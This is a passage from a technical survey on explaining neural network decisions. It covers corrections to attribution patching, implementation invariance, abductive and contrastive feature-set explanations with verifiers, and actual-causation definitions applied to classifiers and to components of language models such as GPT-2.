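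It takes less computation to measure a few components exactly and use their errors to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many components' errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They patch a small representative sample, add the sample's median error to every unmeasured estimate, and use their remaining computing time to measure the components with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B this lowered the average error by 17 to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to measure only the components with the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B it lowered the error by 14 to 18% while measuring about 1% of the neurons in a layer. Corrections learned from earlier prompts were less reliable. They greatly improved estimates of heads' average effects on factual recall, but made them 52% worse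 on the Mary-and-John task in Qwen2.5-7B.

These corrections are all meant to match the effect of patching one component. When components are redundant, that effect is zero, so even a perfect estimate for $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ would be 0 for each input.

### Gradients for a joint removal

In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) aim to estimate the effect of removing several components together. They refer to Judea Pearl's example of two soldiers in a firing squad, which has the same structure as the example of the two matches.

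They found the same pattern inside attention. Suppose a head puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three tokens, and the values it copies from them are 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. If we ablate the first token's score, the softmax moves its weight to the second token and the output is still 1. The gradient vanishes too. With $s_j$ as the weight on token $j$ and $g_j$ as the slope of the output with respect to that weight, the slope with respect to the token's score is

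$$s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

For the first token this is 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0. Recomputing the softmax exactly, as AtP\* does, cannot help, because the true effect of ablating one score is also zero.

Their method, GIM, flattens the softmax during the backward pass by raising its temperature. If the three scores are 5, 5 and 0, doubling the temperature raises the third token's weight from 0.3% to 3.9%. Attention copies different information from the third token, so the gradient no longer cancels. GIM also freezes the normalization scale, as one would to block repair by rescaling, and halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

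Edin and colleagues found attention scores that compensate for each other in every input they examined, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. GIM averaged 2.13 on a benchmark score for how much of a model's performance a circuit preserves, while the best version of integrated gradients averaged 1.56. The two methods were about equal on the benchmark's other score. In a separate test on input words, dropping GIM's softmax change usually made little difference, while dropping either of its other two changes often made results much worse. GIM's gains are therefore weak evidence that earlier methods' errors came from redundancy in attention.

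Zhang and Wang found GIM less accurate than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons with single-head patching. This is to be expected, because GIM is designed to estimate a joint effect. Edin and colleagues say that the joint effect is the right one only if the change being studied would alter all the interacting scores, and that they "naively assumed" it would.

### The same function by two routes

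Even if every estimate is exact, some attribution methods cannot distinguish two networks that compute the same function in different ways. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, a condition they call implementation invariance. Integrated gradients satisfies it, and so does any other method that depends only on the function from inputs to output.

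- In the forest fire, $Y = S \lor B$.
- In the rock-throwing story, $H = B \land \lnot S$ and $Y = S \lor H$.

If S is on, Y is on in both networks. If S is off, H equals B, so Y equals B in both. The networks have the same output for all four input settings, so an implementation-invariant method must give them the same scores. But the two matches have the same causal role in the fire, whereas Suzy's throw shattered the bottle and Billy's did not. No such method can give scores that reflect both facts, however many inputs we test.

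The argument also covers gradients if we let the variables take any value between 0 and 1. The fire example becomes $Y = S + B - SB$, and the rock-throwing example becomes $H = B(1 - S)$ and $Y = S + H$. Substituting $H$ into the rock-throwing equation for $Y$ gives the fire equation, so the two examples have the same function of $S$ and $B$ and the same gradients. At $S = B = 1$, the results are as follows.

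| Measure | Fire: S, B | Rocks: S, B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Removing one input | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Shapley values | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Gradient with H held at 0 | no H to hold | 1, 0 |

In the fire example, integrated gradients and Shapley values recover the shared credit that the plain gradient misses, but they also give Billy half the credit for shattering the bottle. Only the last row distinguishes the two networks, and it requires looking inside them.

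Urbaniak and colleagues report this for the bank that rejects Alice without checking her credit. SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, splits the responsibility roughly evenly between her sex and her credit. When their own method holds no internal variables fixed, it makes a similar mistake and ranks her credit above her sex. When it holds fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check, it ranks her sex first.

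Sundararajan and colleagues have a good reason for wanting implementation invariance. Training can reach different parameters that compute the same function, and the difference does not matter to someone who only wants to know which inputs the prediction depends on. It does matter to Alice, because the bank's function would be the same if it had checked her credit first. The proof does not apply to methods that violate implementation invariance, such as DeepLIFT, but violating it does not guarantee that their scores reflect the computation that produced the output.

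GradDrop comes closer, since setting a layer's gradient to zero amounts to holding that layer at its actual output, so each layer in turn serves as a witness. In the rock-throwing network, dropping the layer that contains H gives Suzy's throw a positive score and leaves Billy's at 0. In a real network the compensation may run through several layers, and GradDrop holds only one at a time. It also does little to find the backups themselves. Gong and colleagues found that it ranked GPT-2 small's backup heads only slightly better than plain attribution patching did.

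An inaccurate estimate can even identify the right cause. Suppose John starts with a lead of 1 over Mary, head P adds 3 to Mary's margin, and head Q adds 3 only if P's output falls below 1. Mary leads by 2. The slope with respect to P is 1, so attribution patching predicts that zeroing P will reduce her margin by 3. But when P is zeroed, Q adds 3 instead, and the margin stays at 2. An analyst who follows the usual procedure of checking large estimates by ablation will dismiss P as a false positive, although P put Mary ahead on this prompt.

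## Minimal sets of inputs that fix or flip a classifier's decision

Telling Suzy's throw from Billy's requires looking inside the network, but many people who want a decision explained ask only about the inputs. A rejected loan applicant may want to know which facts about her determined the decision, and which would have had to be different for her to get the loan. Researchers in formal explainable AI answer with sets of input features instead of scores such as Shapley values, and prove that each set has the property they claim.

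### Sets that guarantee a decision and sets that flip it

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines two kinds of feature set for a classifier's decision on one input. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose actual values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can flip the decision if their values change while the others stay fixed. Minimal means that the set stops working if we drop any feature from it, though a different set may have fewer features.

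Let $v_i$ be the actual value of feature $i$, $f$ the classifier and $c$ its decision. A set $X$ guarantees the decision, and a set $Y$ can flip it, if

$$\forall x:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow f(x) = c \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists x:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \land f(x) \neq c$$

Three small classifiers, each with all its features on, have these explanations:

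| Classifier | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ or $x_2$ | {1}, {2} | {1, 2} |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | {1, 2} | {1}, {2} |
| At least two of three votes | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} |

For "$x_1$ or $x_2$", either feature is enough by itself, so we have to switch both off to change the answer. In the vote, any two yes votes pass the motion, and any two voters can defeat it by switching to no.

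The two columns determine each other. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with every set in the collection. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the abductive explanations of a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. In the first row, the minimal sets that hit {1, 2} are {1} and {2}, and the only minimal set that hits both {1} and {2} is {1, 2}. In the vote, any single voter misses the pair formed by the other two, so a hitting set needs two voters.

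They derive this from Reiter's theorem on diagnosing faults, but there is also a short direct argument. Suppose a set $X$ shares no feature with some contrastive explanation. Then changing only features outside $X$ can flip the decision, so $X$ does not guarantee it. Conversely, if $X$ does not guarantee the decision, some change outside $X$ flips it, and the changed features contain a contrastive explanation that shares no feature with $X$. So a set guarantees the decision exactly when it shares a feature with every contrastive explanation.

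The theorem also reveals an error in the paper's analysis of its running example, a decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip a book. The tree predicts "skips" if the text is long. If the text is short, it predicts "reads" when the thread is new or the author is known. Ignatiev and colleagues consider a short text in a new thread by a known author, and conclude that "short and new" is the only abductive explanation for "reads". But the contrastive explanations are {length} and {thread, author}, so {length, author} must also be a minimal hitting set, and "short and known" is enough for "reads". This second explanation is easy to miss because the tree checks the author only when the thread is not new, so this input's path never reaches that test.

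### The same sets as actual causes

These definitions come from logic, but for many classifiers they agree with the definitions of actual cause. Suppose the causal model contains only the input features and the decision, and no feature influences another. Holding other features at their actual values then adds nothing, as with the ten parallel heads, because they would have kept those values anyway. AC2 therefore requires only that some change to the candidate set flips the decision, and AC3 requires that no proper subset of it can do this, so the causes are exactly the contrastive explanations. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use the same step in a proof about classifiers whose inputs are independent in this sense.

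Woydt and colleagues criticize counterfactual explanations, which look for an input change that changes the output, for applying the but-for test without a witness and so missing preemption and overdetermination. If the inputs are independent, the analyst loses nothing by leaving out the witness, as long as they also change features jointly.

The equivalence holds only if the model leaves out everything between input and output. The forest fire and the rock-throwing network compute the same function, so the only contrastive explanation in both is the pair {S, B}. But Suzy's throw is a cause by itself once the model includes Billy's hit.

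Each abductive explanation is a sufficient set of the kind used in the NESS test. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a feature belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one. So with independent inputs, a feature passes the NESS test exactly when it is part of a cause under the 2015 definition, although the two accounts group features differently. The 2005 definition can also count other factors as causes, such as Jane's half dose of poison when Julie gave a full one.

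### Proving that a set is enough

The guarantee covers every value of the free features, so testing individual inputs can refute it but can't prove it. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) therefore checks each candidate set with a neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in a given region receives a different class.

The simplest technique is interval bound propagation. The verifier replaces each free feature with the range of values it can take, then computes each neuron's range from the ranges of its inputs, layer by layer to the output. If the original class's margin over every other class is positive throughout its range, the set of fixed features guarantees the decision.

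The ranges can be too wide to settle the question. Suppose a free feature runs from 0 to 1 and feeds two neurons that each output a copy of it, and the margin is 0.6 plus the first neuron minus the second. The margin is always 0.6, but the interval method bounds each neuron separately between 0 and 1, so it puts the margin between 0.6 + 0 − 1 = −0.4 and 0.6 + 1 − 0 = 1.6. Branch-and-bound can split the feature's range in half and bound the margin on each half. The lower bound is 0.6 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.1 for values from 0 to 0.5, and 0.6 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.1 for values from 0.5 to 1. Both are positive, which proves the guarantee. Linear bound propagation, which *Verified SHAP* (2026) describes alongside the interval method, carries linear functions back from the output to the input, so the two copies would cancel without any splitting.

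To find a minimal set, the program starts with all features fixed and goes through them one at a time. It frees a feature if the verifier can prove that the decision stays the same however this feature and those already freed vary together, and otherwise keeps it fixed. One pass is enough, because a set that doesn't guarantee the decision still won't after the program removes more features. The set it finds can depend on the order. For "$x_1$ or $x_2$", the program frees whichever feature it considers first and reports the other.

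*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that it is often faster to collect contrastive examples first and then have a solver find the smallest set of features that includes at least one from each example. That set is an abductive explanation with the fewest possible features.

### How large a network can be

Each verifier query can take exponential time in the worst case. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) reduces this work by using interval bounds throughout and calling an exact solver only where the bounds are inconclusive. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, report that optimal explanations had been hard to compute for networks with more than tens of nonlinear activations. They reuse the results of earlier queries and start each search for a counterexample from the point that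 came closest to being one in the previous search.

On a network with 100 activations that classifies handwritten digits, their program took an average of 48 seconds per image, compared with 243 for the one-feature-at-a-time method. It returned a set of about 83 pixels. On a network with 230,000 activations, they had to accept an incomplete answer. They gave the verifier 60 seconds per question and sorted the pixels into three groups: those it proved irrelevant, those for which it found a change that flips the class, and those it left undecided. This took 74 minutes per image, averaged over only three images. About 457 of the 784 pixels remained in the explanation, including 249 that the verifier had left undecided.

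Two features of the set-up make even this result weaker than the definition. Other researchers built the large network and trained it to withstand small changes to its input, which probably makes it easier to verify than an ordinary network of the same size. Also, each free pixel could move by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than take any value.

In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the earlier program VeriX failed on most image tasks when each hidden layer had 200 neurons, but did well on medical data with few features. One of the paper's own methods scaled well on images of traffic signs, but the explanations are logical formulas that can run to hundreds of megabytes. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reports that verifiers now routinely handle moderately large convolutional networks, but that transformers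 remain a significant challenge. A certified abductive explanation of a language model's output, such as why it wrote "Mary", is therefore unlikely.

### Settling for a high probability

The sets can be smaller if we require only that the decision probably stays the same when the free features vary at random. Suppose three people vote yes, yes and no, and the motion needs two yes votes. The only abductive explanation is the pair of yes votes. If we fix only the first voter's yes and choose the other two votes by fair coin flips, the motion passes unless both are no, which gives a probability of 75%. An analyst who accepts that probability can report the first vote alone.

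That explanation leaves out a but-for cause, since the motion fails if the second voter switches. The set {1} shares no feature with the contrastive explanation {2}, so the duality no longer holds. Fixing another feature can also lower the probability. If we fix the third voter's no as well as the first voter's yes, it falls from 3/4 to 1/2. A program that removes features one at a time can therefore stop at a set that contains a smaller qualifying set. The result also depends on the probabilities we assign to the votes. If the second and third voters each vote yes only 30% of the time, the first voter's yes means the motion passes with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

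### When one input influences another

Contrastive explanations no longer correspond to causes if some features depend on others. Chockler and Halpern give a simple example where $A$ copies $B$, and $C$ is on if either is on. When all three are on, $A$ guarantees $C$. But $A$ is not part of any cause of $C$ under the 2015 definition, because $B$ is a cause by itself. Turning $B$ off also turns $A$ off, and therefore $C$. If we ignored the copying, $C$ would be overdetermined, as in the example of the two matches, and $A$ and $B$ together would be the cause.

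In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) work through a more realistic case. A bank's neural network estimates the risk that an applicant will default, and the bank treats a score of 0.5 or more as high risk. The network takes five yes-or-no features as input, which influence one another as follows.

- High income can lead to high expenses.
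- High expenses without high income can lead to negative cashflow.
- Negative cashflow without a guarantor indicates unsecured exposure.
- Income and the presence of a guarantor depend on nothing else in the model.

Each of the first three rules has a background factor that, when on, reverses the rule's result. One applicant has high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. Her cashflow and exposure both differ from what the rules give, so the background factors for both are on. The network gives her a risk of 0.66. She has no guarantor in any of the following changes.

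| Change | Expenses | Negative cashflow | Unsecured exposure | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | high | yes | no | high risk (0.66) |
| Lower the expenses | not high | yes | no | low risk (0.41) |
| Repair the cashflow | high | no | yes | high risk |
| Repair the cashflow, hold exposure at "no" | high | no | no | low risk |

High expenses are a but-for cause. Negative cashflow is not, because repairing it creates unsecured exposure, which keeps the risk high. If we repair cashflow but hold exposure at its actual value, the decision flips, so negative cashflow is a cause with exposure as the witness. Negative cashflow corresponds to Suzy's throw, and the absence of exposure to Billy's miss. The backup exists because of how the model encodes exceptions. The background factor reverses the exposure rule for this applicant, so in the model, improving her finances exposes the bank, which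 would be a strange thing to believe about a real person.

Strobel and colleagues say that {cashflow, expenses} is the only minimal sufficient set, and argue that it conceals that either feature alone can flip the decision. But by the duality, if this set is the only abductive explanation, each of its members is a contrastive explanation by itself. So the set shows that either feature alone can flip the decision, and here it omits only the witness.

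For a second applicant, dependencies between features change the causes themselves. She has high expenses, unsecured exposure and a guarantor, but neither high income nor negative cashflow. If we treat the features as independent, the causes of her high-risk rating are {income, expenses}, {income, exposure} and {expenses, exposure}, and the abductive explanations are the same three pairs, as in the vote of three. Under the model's equations, giving her a high income also lowers her expenses, because the background factor for expenses is on. Income is therefore a cause by itself, and the two pairs that contain it are no longer minimal. {expenses, exposure} remains a cause, with cashflow as the witness.

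### Finding every cause of a prediction

In a test under the 2015 definition, each feature belongs to the candidate cause, is held at its actual value, or follows its equation. With 28 features, that gives up to $3^{28}$ combinations, about 23 trillion. Strobel and colleagues avoid checking them one by one by treating the task as a verification problem.

1. The program takes candidate causes in order of size and skips any that contain a cause it has already found, which enforces AC3.
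2. It sets the candidate's features to their opposite values and marks every other feature as undecided between the two remaining roles.
3. It computes the range of values that each undecided feature could have and passes the ranges through the network to get a range for the risk. To do this it replaces the logical operations with arithmetic that agrees with them on 0 and 1, for instance $ab$ for "a and b" and $a + b - 2ab$ for "exactly one of a and b".
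4. If the whole range is at or above 0.5, nothing that these roles allow can flip the decision, and the program drops that branch. If the whole range is below 0.5, the candidate is a cause. Otherwise the program picks the undecided feature with the widest range, tries it in each of its two roles, and repeats step 3.

For the first applicant's income, the initial risk range was 0.08 to 1.00, which was inconclusive because it spanned the 0.5 threshold. After the program split on cashflow and expenses, all four resulting ranges stayed above the threshold, so income is not a cause. For cashflow, one split on exposure was enough to settle the question. The risk stayed high when exposure followed its equation but fell below 0.5 when the program held exposure fixed.

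Strobel and colleagues prove that the program finds all and only the causes, each with a smallest witness. They tested it on randomly generated causal models that fed networks with 480 hidden units, with a limit of 180 seconds per run. The program finished every run with up to 28 features, taking a median of 34.5 seconds with 28, but a third of the runs with 30 features timed out. Checking every combination took a median of 92 seconds with 20 features, compared with 5.8 for the program, and never finished within the limit with 22 or more. Network size hardly affected the program's running time, which was about four seconds with ten features whether the network had 96 hidden units or 8,160.

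In 68.7% of the 115 runs that finished, the prediction had more than one minimal cause, and in almost 30% it had at least fifteen. A tool that returns only one explanation would usually have left out others that were just as good.

They also applied the program to a network that flags households whose eligibility for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, a reviewer should check again. The network was trained on SNAP records and reads 20 yes-or-no features, ten of which follow from the others by the programme's rules. The flagged households had only 11 distinct profiles. Treating the 20 features as independent raises the median number of causes per profile from 23 to 50. Strobel and colleagues count 14.9% of the causes found this way as spurious, because changing those features no longer removes the flag once the derived features are recomputed.

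The 14.9% is better read as the share of proposed changes that would not work if someone made them in the world and let the consequences follow. Recomputing everything else is only the but-for test. The program found these sets by holding all the derived features at their actual values, and under that condition every set removes the flag. Each set therefore satisfies AC2, and either is a cause or contains one. The first loan applicant's negative cashflow would also fail the but-for test, although the program correctly reports it as a cause.

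Ignoring dependencies probably did more harm by making causes too large than by making them spurious. On the random models, 74.3% of the causes found by assuming independence still worked but were not minimal, and only 5.0% were spurious in the sense above. Assuming independence recovered only a third of the true minimal causes.

### Separate regions of one image

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) applies actual causation to pixels. Its causal model has a variable for each pixel, which is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it is masked, and an output variable that records whether the classifier still gives the original class. An explanation is a minimal set of pixels that restores the original class when all other pixels are masked. When the whole image is masked, the absence of those pixels is a cause of the classifier's failure to give the original class. Restoring them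 is a form of denoising, applied to an image instead of a network's activations.

The paper also gives each pixel a degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it. This is the usual $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of other pixels needed before this one makes the difference. If the smallest explanation containing a pixel has 100 pixels, $k$ is 99.

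One image can have several such explanations. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, look for more than one by querying the classifier repeatedly. Suppose a classifier outputs "dog" when given only the animal's head, and also when given only its hind legs and tail. The output is then overdetermined. A tool that highlights only the head gives a correct but incomplete explanation, and a user who covers the head and still gets "dog" may wrongly conclude that the explanation was false.

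Pixels that are enough to produce a label when the rest of an image is masked may not be enough when more of it is visible. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) give an example in which ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, labels both a photograph of a ladybug and a small set of its pixels "ladybug". Adding ten or twenty more pixels from the photograph to the small set (the paper gives both figures) changes the label to "adolescent newt". The small set is therefore not an abductive explanation, which must guarantee the label whatever values the other pixels take. Kelly and Chockler prove that causal explanations are equivalent to abductive ones, but that can hold only if causal explanations also guarantee the label for all those values.

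They therefore also look for sets that are both sufficient and necessary: the class stays the same if only these pixels are visible and changes if only these are masked. For a photograph that the network classified as a washbasin with 60% confidence, the small sufficient set gave the same label with only 4% confidence. A set that was also necessary gave it with 76% confidence, more than the whole photograph did, and masking that set changed the label to "toilet seat". Computing all these sets took about six seconds per image on ResNet50. This is fast because the algorithms are approximate and only query the classifier, so there is no proof for these sets like the one that took De Palma and colleagues over an hour.

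### Guarantees about inputs that never occur

An abductive explanation must guarantee the classifier's decision for all values of the other features, including combinations that would never occur in practice. For example, the other pixels of a photograph could be random noise, or a household could fail every eligibility test while its "eligible" feature is set to "yes". Critics can object that this requirement makes explanations longer than necessary, because the chosen features must also rule out flips that could never happen.

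A two-feature classifier shows that they can change more than the length. Suppose the output is on only if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both on, and that in practice the two features always agree. If we allow all four combinations, the only abductive explanation is {1, 2}, and each feature is a contrastive explanation by itself. If we allow only the two combinations that occur, either feature is enough to guarantee the output, and the only way to flip it is to change both. The same decision changes from one that needed both features to one that is overdetermined. (The duality survives, because the argument for it never assumed that every combination was possible.)

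One way to keep every input close to a real one is to limit how far each pixel can change. De Palma and colleagues let each pixel of a handwritten digit change by up to 0.25, and each pixel of a colour photograph by only 8/255 or 16/255. A carefully chosen small change may still never occur naturally, however, and the resulting explanation doesn't establish how the classifier would treat a different picture that shared the selected pixels.

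Chockler and Halpern reply that Halpern's definition of explanation is already relative to a set of contexts, which the person asking can choose. An analyst can leave out contexts she considers impossible or irrelevant, and the explanation then has to hold only in the rest. The difficulty is deciding which contexts to leave out. For loan applications a handful of rules may be enough, and Strobel and colleagues write such dependencies into the model. Even so, their witnesses can fix a feature at a value that its own equation would not give it. To show that negative cashflow was a cause, they had to consider the first applicant with healthy cashflow and no exposure, a combination that the model rules out for her unless someone intervenes.

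Nobody can write down rules that separate realistic photographs from other images, so a verifier has no definition of which images to check. Kelly and Chockler instead use other images as the mask. They paste the candidate pixels onto several backgrounds and require the classifier to give the original label each time. This makes the test finite, and every background can be a real photograph, but the composites are still not real photographs.

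## Too many causes and too many candidate sets in large networks

A program can list every cause of a loan decision when the model has 28 yes-or-no features. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons at each token position. At that size, nearly every neuron is a cause, or part of a cause, of nearly every answer under the definitions of actual causation, and there are far too many sets of neurons to check.

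### A neuron that adds 0.01

Suppose Mary leads John by 2. Twenty heads add evenly spaced amounts from 0.05 to 0.25 to her margin, for a total of 3. One neuron adds 0.01, and the rest of the network gives John a lead of 1.01. The contributions add, and no component responds to changes in another. The event to explain is that Mary outscores John, and few people would say that the neuron caused it.

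Under the 2005 definition, the neuron counts as a cause. For the contingency, we turn all twenty heads down to 33.5% of their actual outputs, so that they add 1.005 and the margin is 0.005. Clause (a) holds because zeroing the neuron now puts John ahead by 0.005. Clause (b) holds because, with the neuron on, Mary stays ahead however many of the heads we turn down, since each head left at its actual output only raises her margin. AC3 holds automatically for a single component, so the neuron is as much a cause as the strongest head.

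In a real network, later components react to the change, so clause (b) can rule out some contingencies. Suppose turning the heads down triggers a backup that adds 0.5, and we turn them down further until the margin is 0.005 again. Under clause (b), Mary must still win when the backup is set to its actual value of 0. She doesn't, so this contingency fails. We can repair it by holding the backup at 0 as part of the contingency and turning the heads down less. An inhibitor is harder to handle. If weakening the heads releases a component that favours John, as the "can't answer" features in Claude favour an apology, Mary must also win when we don't hold that component down, and she may not. But the neuron counts as a cause if just one contingency works, and there are endless ways to turn twenty heads down.

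Under the 2015 definition, the neuron isn't a cause by itself, because zeroing it with the heads at their actual values leaves Mary ahead by 1.99. It is part of a cause if some set of heads contributes at least 1.99 but less than 2 in total. Zeroing those heads leaves Mary barely ahead, and zeroing the neuron as well puts her level or behind. About 3,500 of the million or so subsets of the twenty heads meet this condition. Each of these subsets, together with the neuron, also satisfies AC3, because the answer doesn't flip if the neuron is left out, and leaving out any one head restores at least 0.05 of Mary's lead, which is more than zeroing the neuron removes.

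A small neuron is left out of the causes only if the other contributions are few and large. In the network with ten heads that contribute 0.4 each, adding the neuron means that zeroing four heads leaves Mary 0.21 ahead and zeroing five leaves her 0.19 behind, so the neuron never decides the answer. But each further component doubles the number of subsets, and with thousands of small contributions there will nearly always be a set whose total comes within 0.01 of the margin, close enough for the neuron to decide the answer. The list of causes becomes too long to be useful well before a network has thousands of components. If a hundred equal neurons carry an answer that survives the loss of any 49 but not of any 50, each set of 50 is a cause, and there are about 10²⁹ such sets.

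All this assumed that the neuron's only alternative value was zero. Suppose its contribution of 0.01 comes from an activation of −0.1 and an output weight that lowers Mary's margin by 0.1 per unit of activation. Setting the activation to 21 changes the contribution to −2.1, and John wins by 0.11. The neuron now passes the but-for test, with a degree of responsibility of 1. GPT-2's activation function has no upper limit, so the same is true of every neuron whose output weight favours John at all, including those that were silent on this prompt.

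### Limiting the values a component can take

An obvious rule is to allow only values that the component takes on real inputs. This excludes 21 if this neuron never exceeds 4 on a large sample of text. But the limit then depends on the sample, because the largest observed activation tends to grow with the amount of text. The definition requires only one alternative value that works, so a single strange document that drives the neuron to 21 would make the neuron a cause of "Mary" on every prompt like this one.

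The rule also doesn't change the other two results. Heads routinely write a third of their usual output, and neurons are often off, so each value in the contingency is ordinary, even if no prompt produces the whole combination.

Urbaniak and colleagues give three criteria for choosing alternatives. The value should be one the model could plausibly produce, the choice should not depend on the outcome being explained, and the choice should reflect the rest of the situation. Choosing 21 because it is large enough to flip the answer violates the second criterion. They also exclude values too close to the actual one, so that the analyst has to specify how big a difference counts. If a normally distributed variable is at its mean, excluding values within 0.2 standard deviations removes about 16% of the distribution, and excluding those within 0.8 removes about 58%.

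If all of a variable's plausible values lie within the excluded range, it has no alternatives. One proposal is to shrink the range or fall back on another distribution. Someone studying a network might prefer to drop such a neuron from the candidates, which would greatly shorten the list. But if a thousand weak neurons jointly produce an answer, this would drop all of them.

### Normality

Another proposal ranks whole situations by how normal they are. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock changed the definition of cause to require that the imagined situation in which the event does not happen be at least as normal as the actual one.

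They were responding in part to a problem Hall raised, that two stories can have the same equations and values but call for different verdicts about causation. The stories of the bodyguard's antidote and the forest fire both have the equation $Y = A \lor B$ with A and B on (for the bodyguard, B is the assassin's restraint). A definition that uses only the equations and values must therefore treat the antidote and the match alike. Yet most people would call the match a cause of the fire but would not call the antidote a cause of survival.

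Normality distinguishes the match from the antidote. To show that a match caused the fire under the 2005 definition, we imagine that nobody dropped a match, which is more normal than the actual case of two arsonists in one forest. To show that the antidote caused survival, we imagine a poisoned cup and no antidote, which is less normal than the actual case, where the assassin does nothing.

The meaning of "normal" is much less clear for activations. It could mean frequent on ordinary text. A name mover has no name to copy on most text, so a situation where the heads write little and the neuron is off may well be more normal than the run on the Mary-and-John prompt. The neuron would then stay on the list of causes. "Normal" could instead mean normal for this prompt, but a forward pass is deterministic and gives one state per prompt, so every alternative would be abnormal and nothing would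 count as a cause.

A compromise is to accept a situation only if some input could produce it. This rules out the witness that makes a name mover a cause in GPT-2 small, since no input is likely to remove the name movers and leave the backups writing exactly what they wrote before. So one reading keeps the neuron in the ranking, another drops the heads that produced the answer, and I know of none that avoids both errors.

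Urbaniak and colleagues assign weights to situations instead of ruling them out. For example, a man drops a lit match beside a fuel pump and starts a fire. In another version, he drops it two hundred feet away and it ignites the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the pump. The dropped match counts as a cause in both versions because each has a witness for it. If the weights favour ordinary circumstances, the man bears less responsibility in the version with the squirrel. They don't claim that this settles the philosophers' counterexamples, and the analyst still has to supply the weights.

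### Responsibility thresholds and coarser variables

If we keep the definitions and report only causes with a high degree of responsibility, no sensible threshold separates the strongest head from the neuron in the network with twenty heads, although the head contributes 25 times as much. The head's degree is 1/10, because nine other heads must change before the answer depends on it, and the neuron's is 1/11.

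A threshold can even select the wrong components. If a single head supplies nearly all of Mary's margin, the neuron has a degree of 1/2, like the small voter beside a large block. Each of the ten equal heads had a degree of only 1/5, so a cut-off of 1/3 would keep the neuron and discard all ten heads, which together produced the answer in their example.

Coarser variables shorten the list more reliably. If we treat each MLP layer as one component, the neuron's 0.01 becomes part of its layer's total. We can then no longer detect preemption inside the layer, or distinguish a layer with one important neuron from a layer with a thousand unimportant ones. In the extreme case, the whole residual stream after the last layer is a but-for cause of every answer the model gives, so citing it doesn't help explain any particular answer.

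### How hard the search is

Even with a sensible list of components and values, the causes still have to be found. Checking a single candidate under the 2015 definition involves two kinds of condition. AC2 holds if some witness and some alternative value prevent the event. Deciding this is a problem in NP, the class of problems where a correct "yes" has a proof that is quick to check, here with one run of the model. AC3 holds only if no smaller set satisfies AC2, which a single run cannot establish.

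Woydt and colleagues report that the combined problem is complete for the class $D_1^P$, so it is as hard as any problem that pairs these two kinds of question. Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles call it NP-complete in *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025), which fits candidates with only one component, since they satisfy AC3 automatically.

Checking a candidate cause is harder when contingencies can use non-actual values. Some contingency must satisfy clause (a) and also pass clause (b) for every subset of the remaining variables. Under the original 2001 definition, the check is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete in general, a class of problems with this "some ... such that every ..." form. Under the 2005 version, it is $D_2^P$-complete, which is at least as hard. No known method for any of these problems avoids exponential time in the worst case.

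Earlier exact programs looked for a single smallest cause in models whose variables were all binary. Woydt and colleagues list all the causes by working backwards from the event.

1. The program starts from the outcome it wants to explain away, such as "the bottle doesn't shatter", and goes back through the equations to find every combination of values compatible with it.
2. It generates sets of variables that might matter, by starting from the outcome and repeatedly replacing a variable with the variables that feed it. They prove that every actual cause, together with some witness for it, turns up as one of these sets.
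3. It splits each set into a candidate cause and a witness in every possible way. A split passes if the stored combinations include one with the actual background conditions and the witness at its actual values.
4. It removes any candidate that contains a smaller one, which enforces AC3.

In the rock-throwing story, the bottle survives if one variable from Suzy's side and one from Billy's are both off, which gives four possible pairs. Two of these pairs include Billy's hit, which was already off and so can serve as the witness. This leaves Suzy's throw and Suzy's hit as the causes.

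The program looks up stored combinations, so it doesn't have to try alternative values one at a time, but its memory use doubles with each added on-or-off variable. On a machine with 32 gigabytes, it finished all 390 test models of up to 15 variables and ran out of memory at 16. Pruning removed over 97% of the sets on average in the larger, denser models, but the worst case is still about $3^a$ lookups, where $a$ is the number of variables upstream of the event. That is 14 million lookups for 15 variables and about 5 × 10⁶⁸ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small.

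### Searching part of the space

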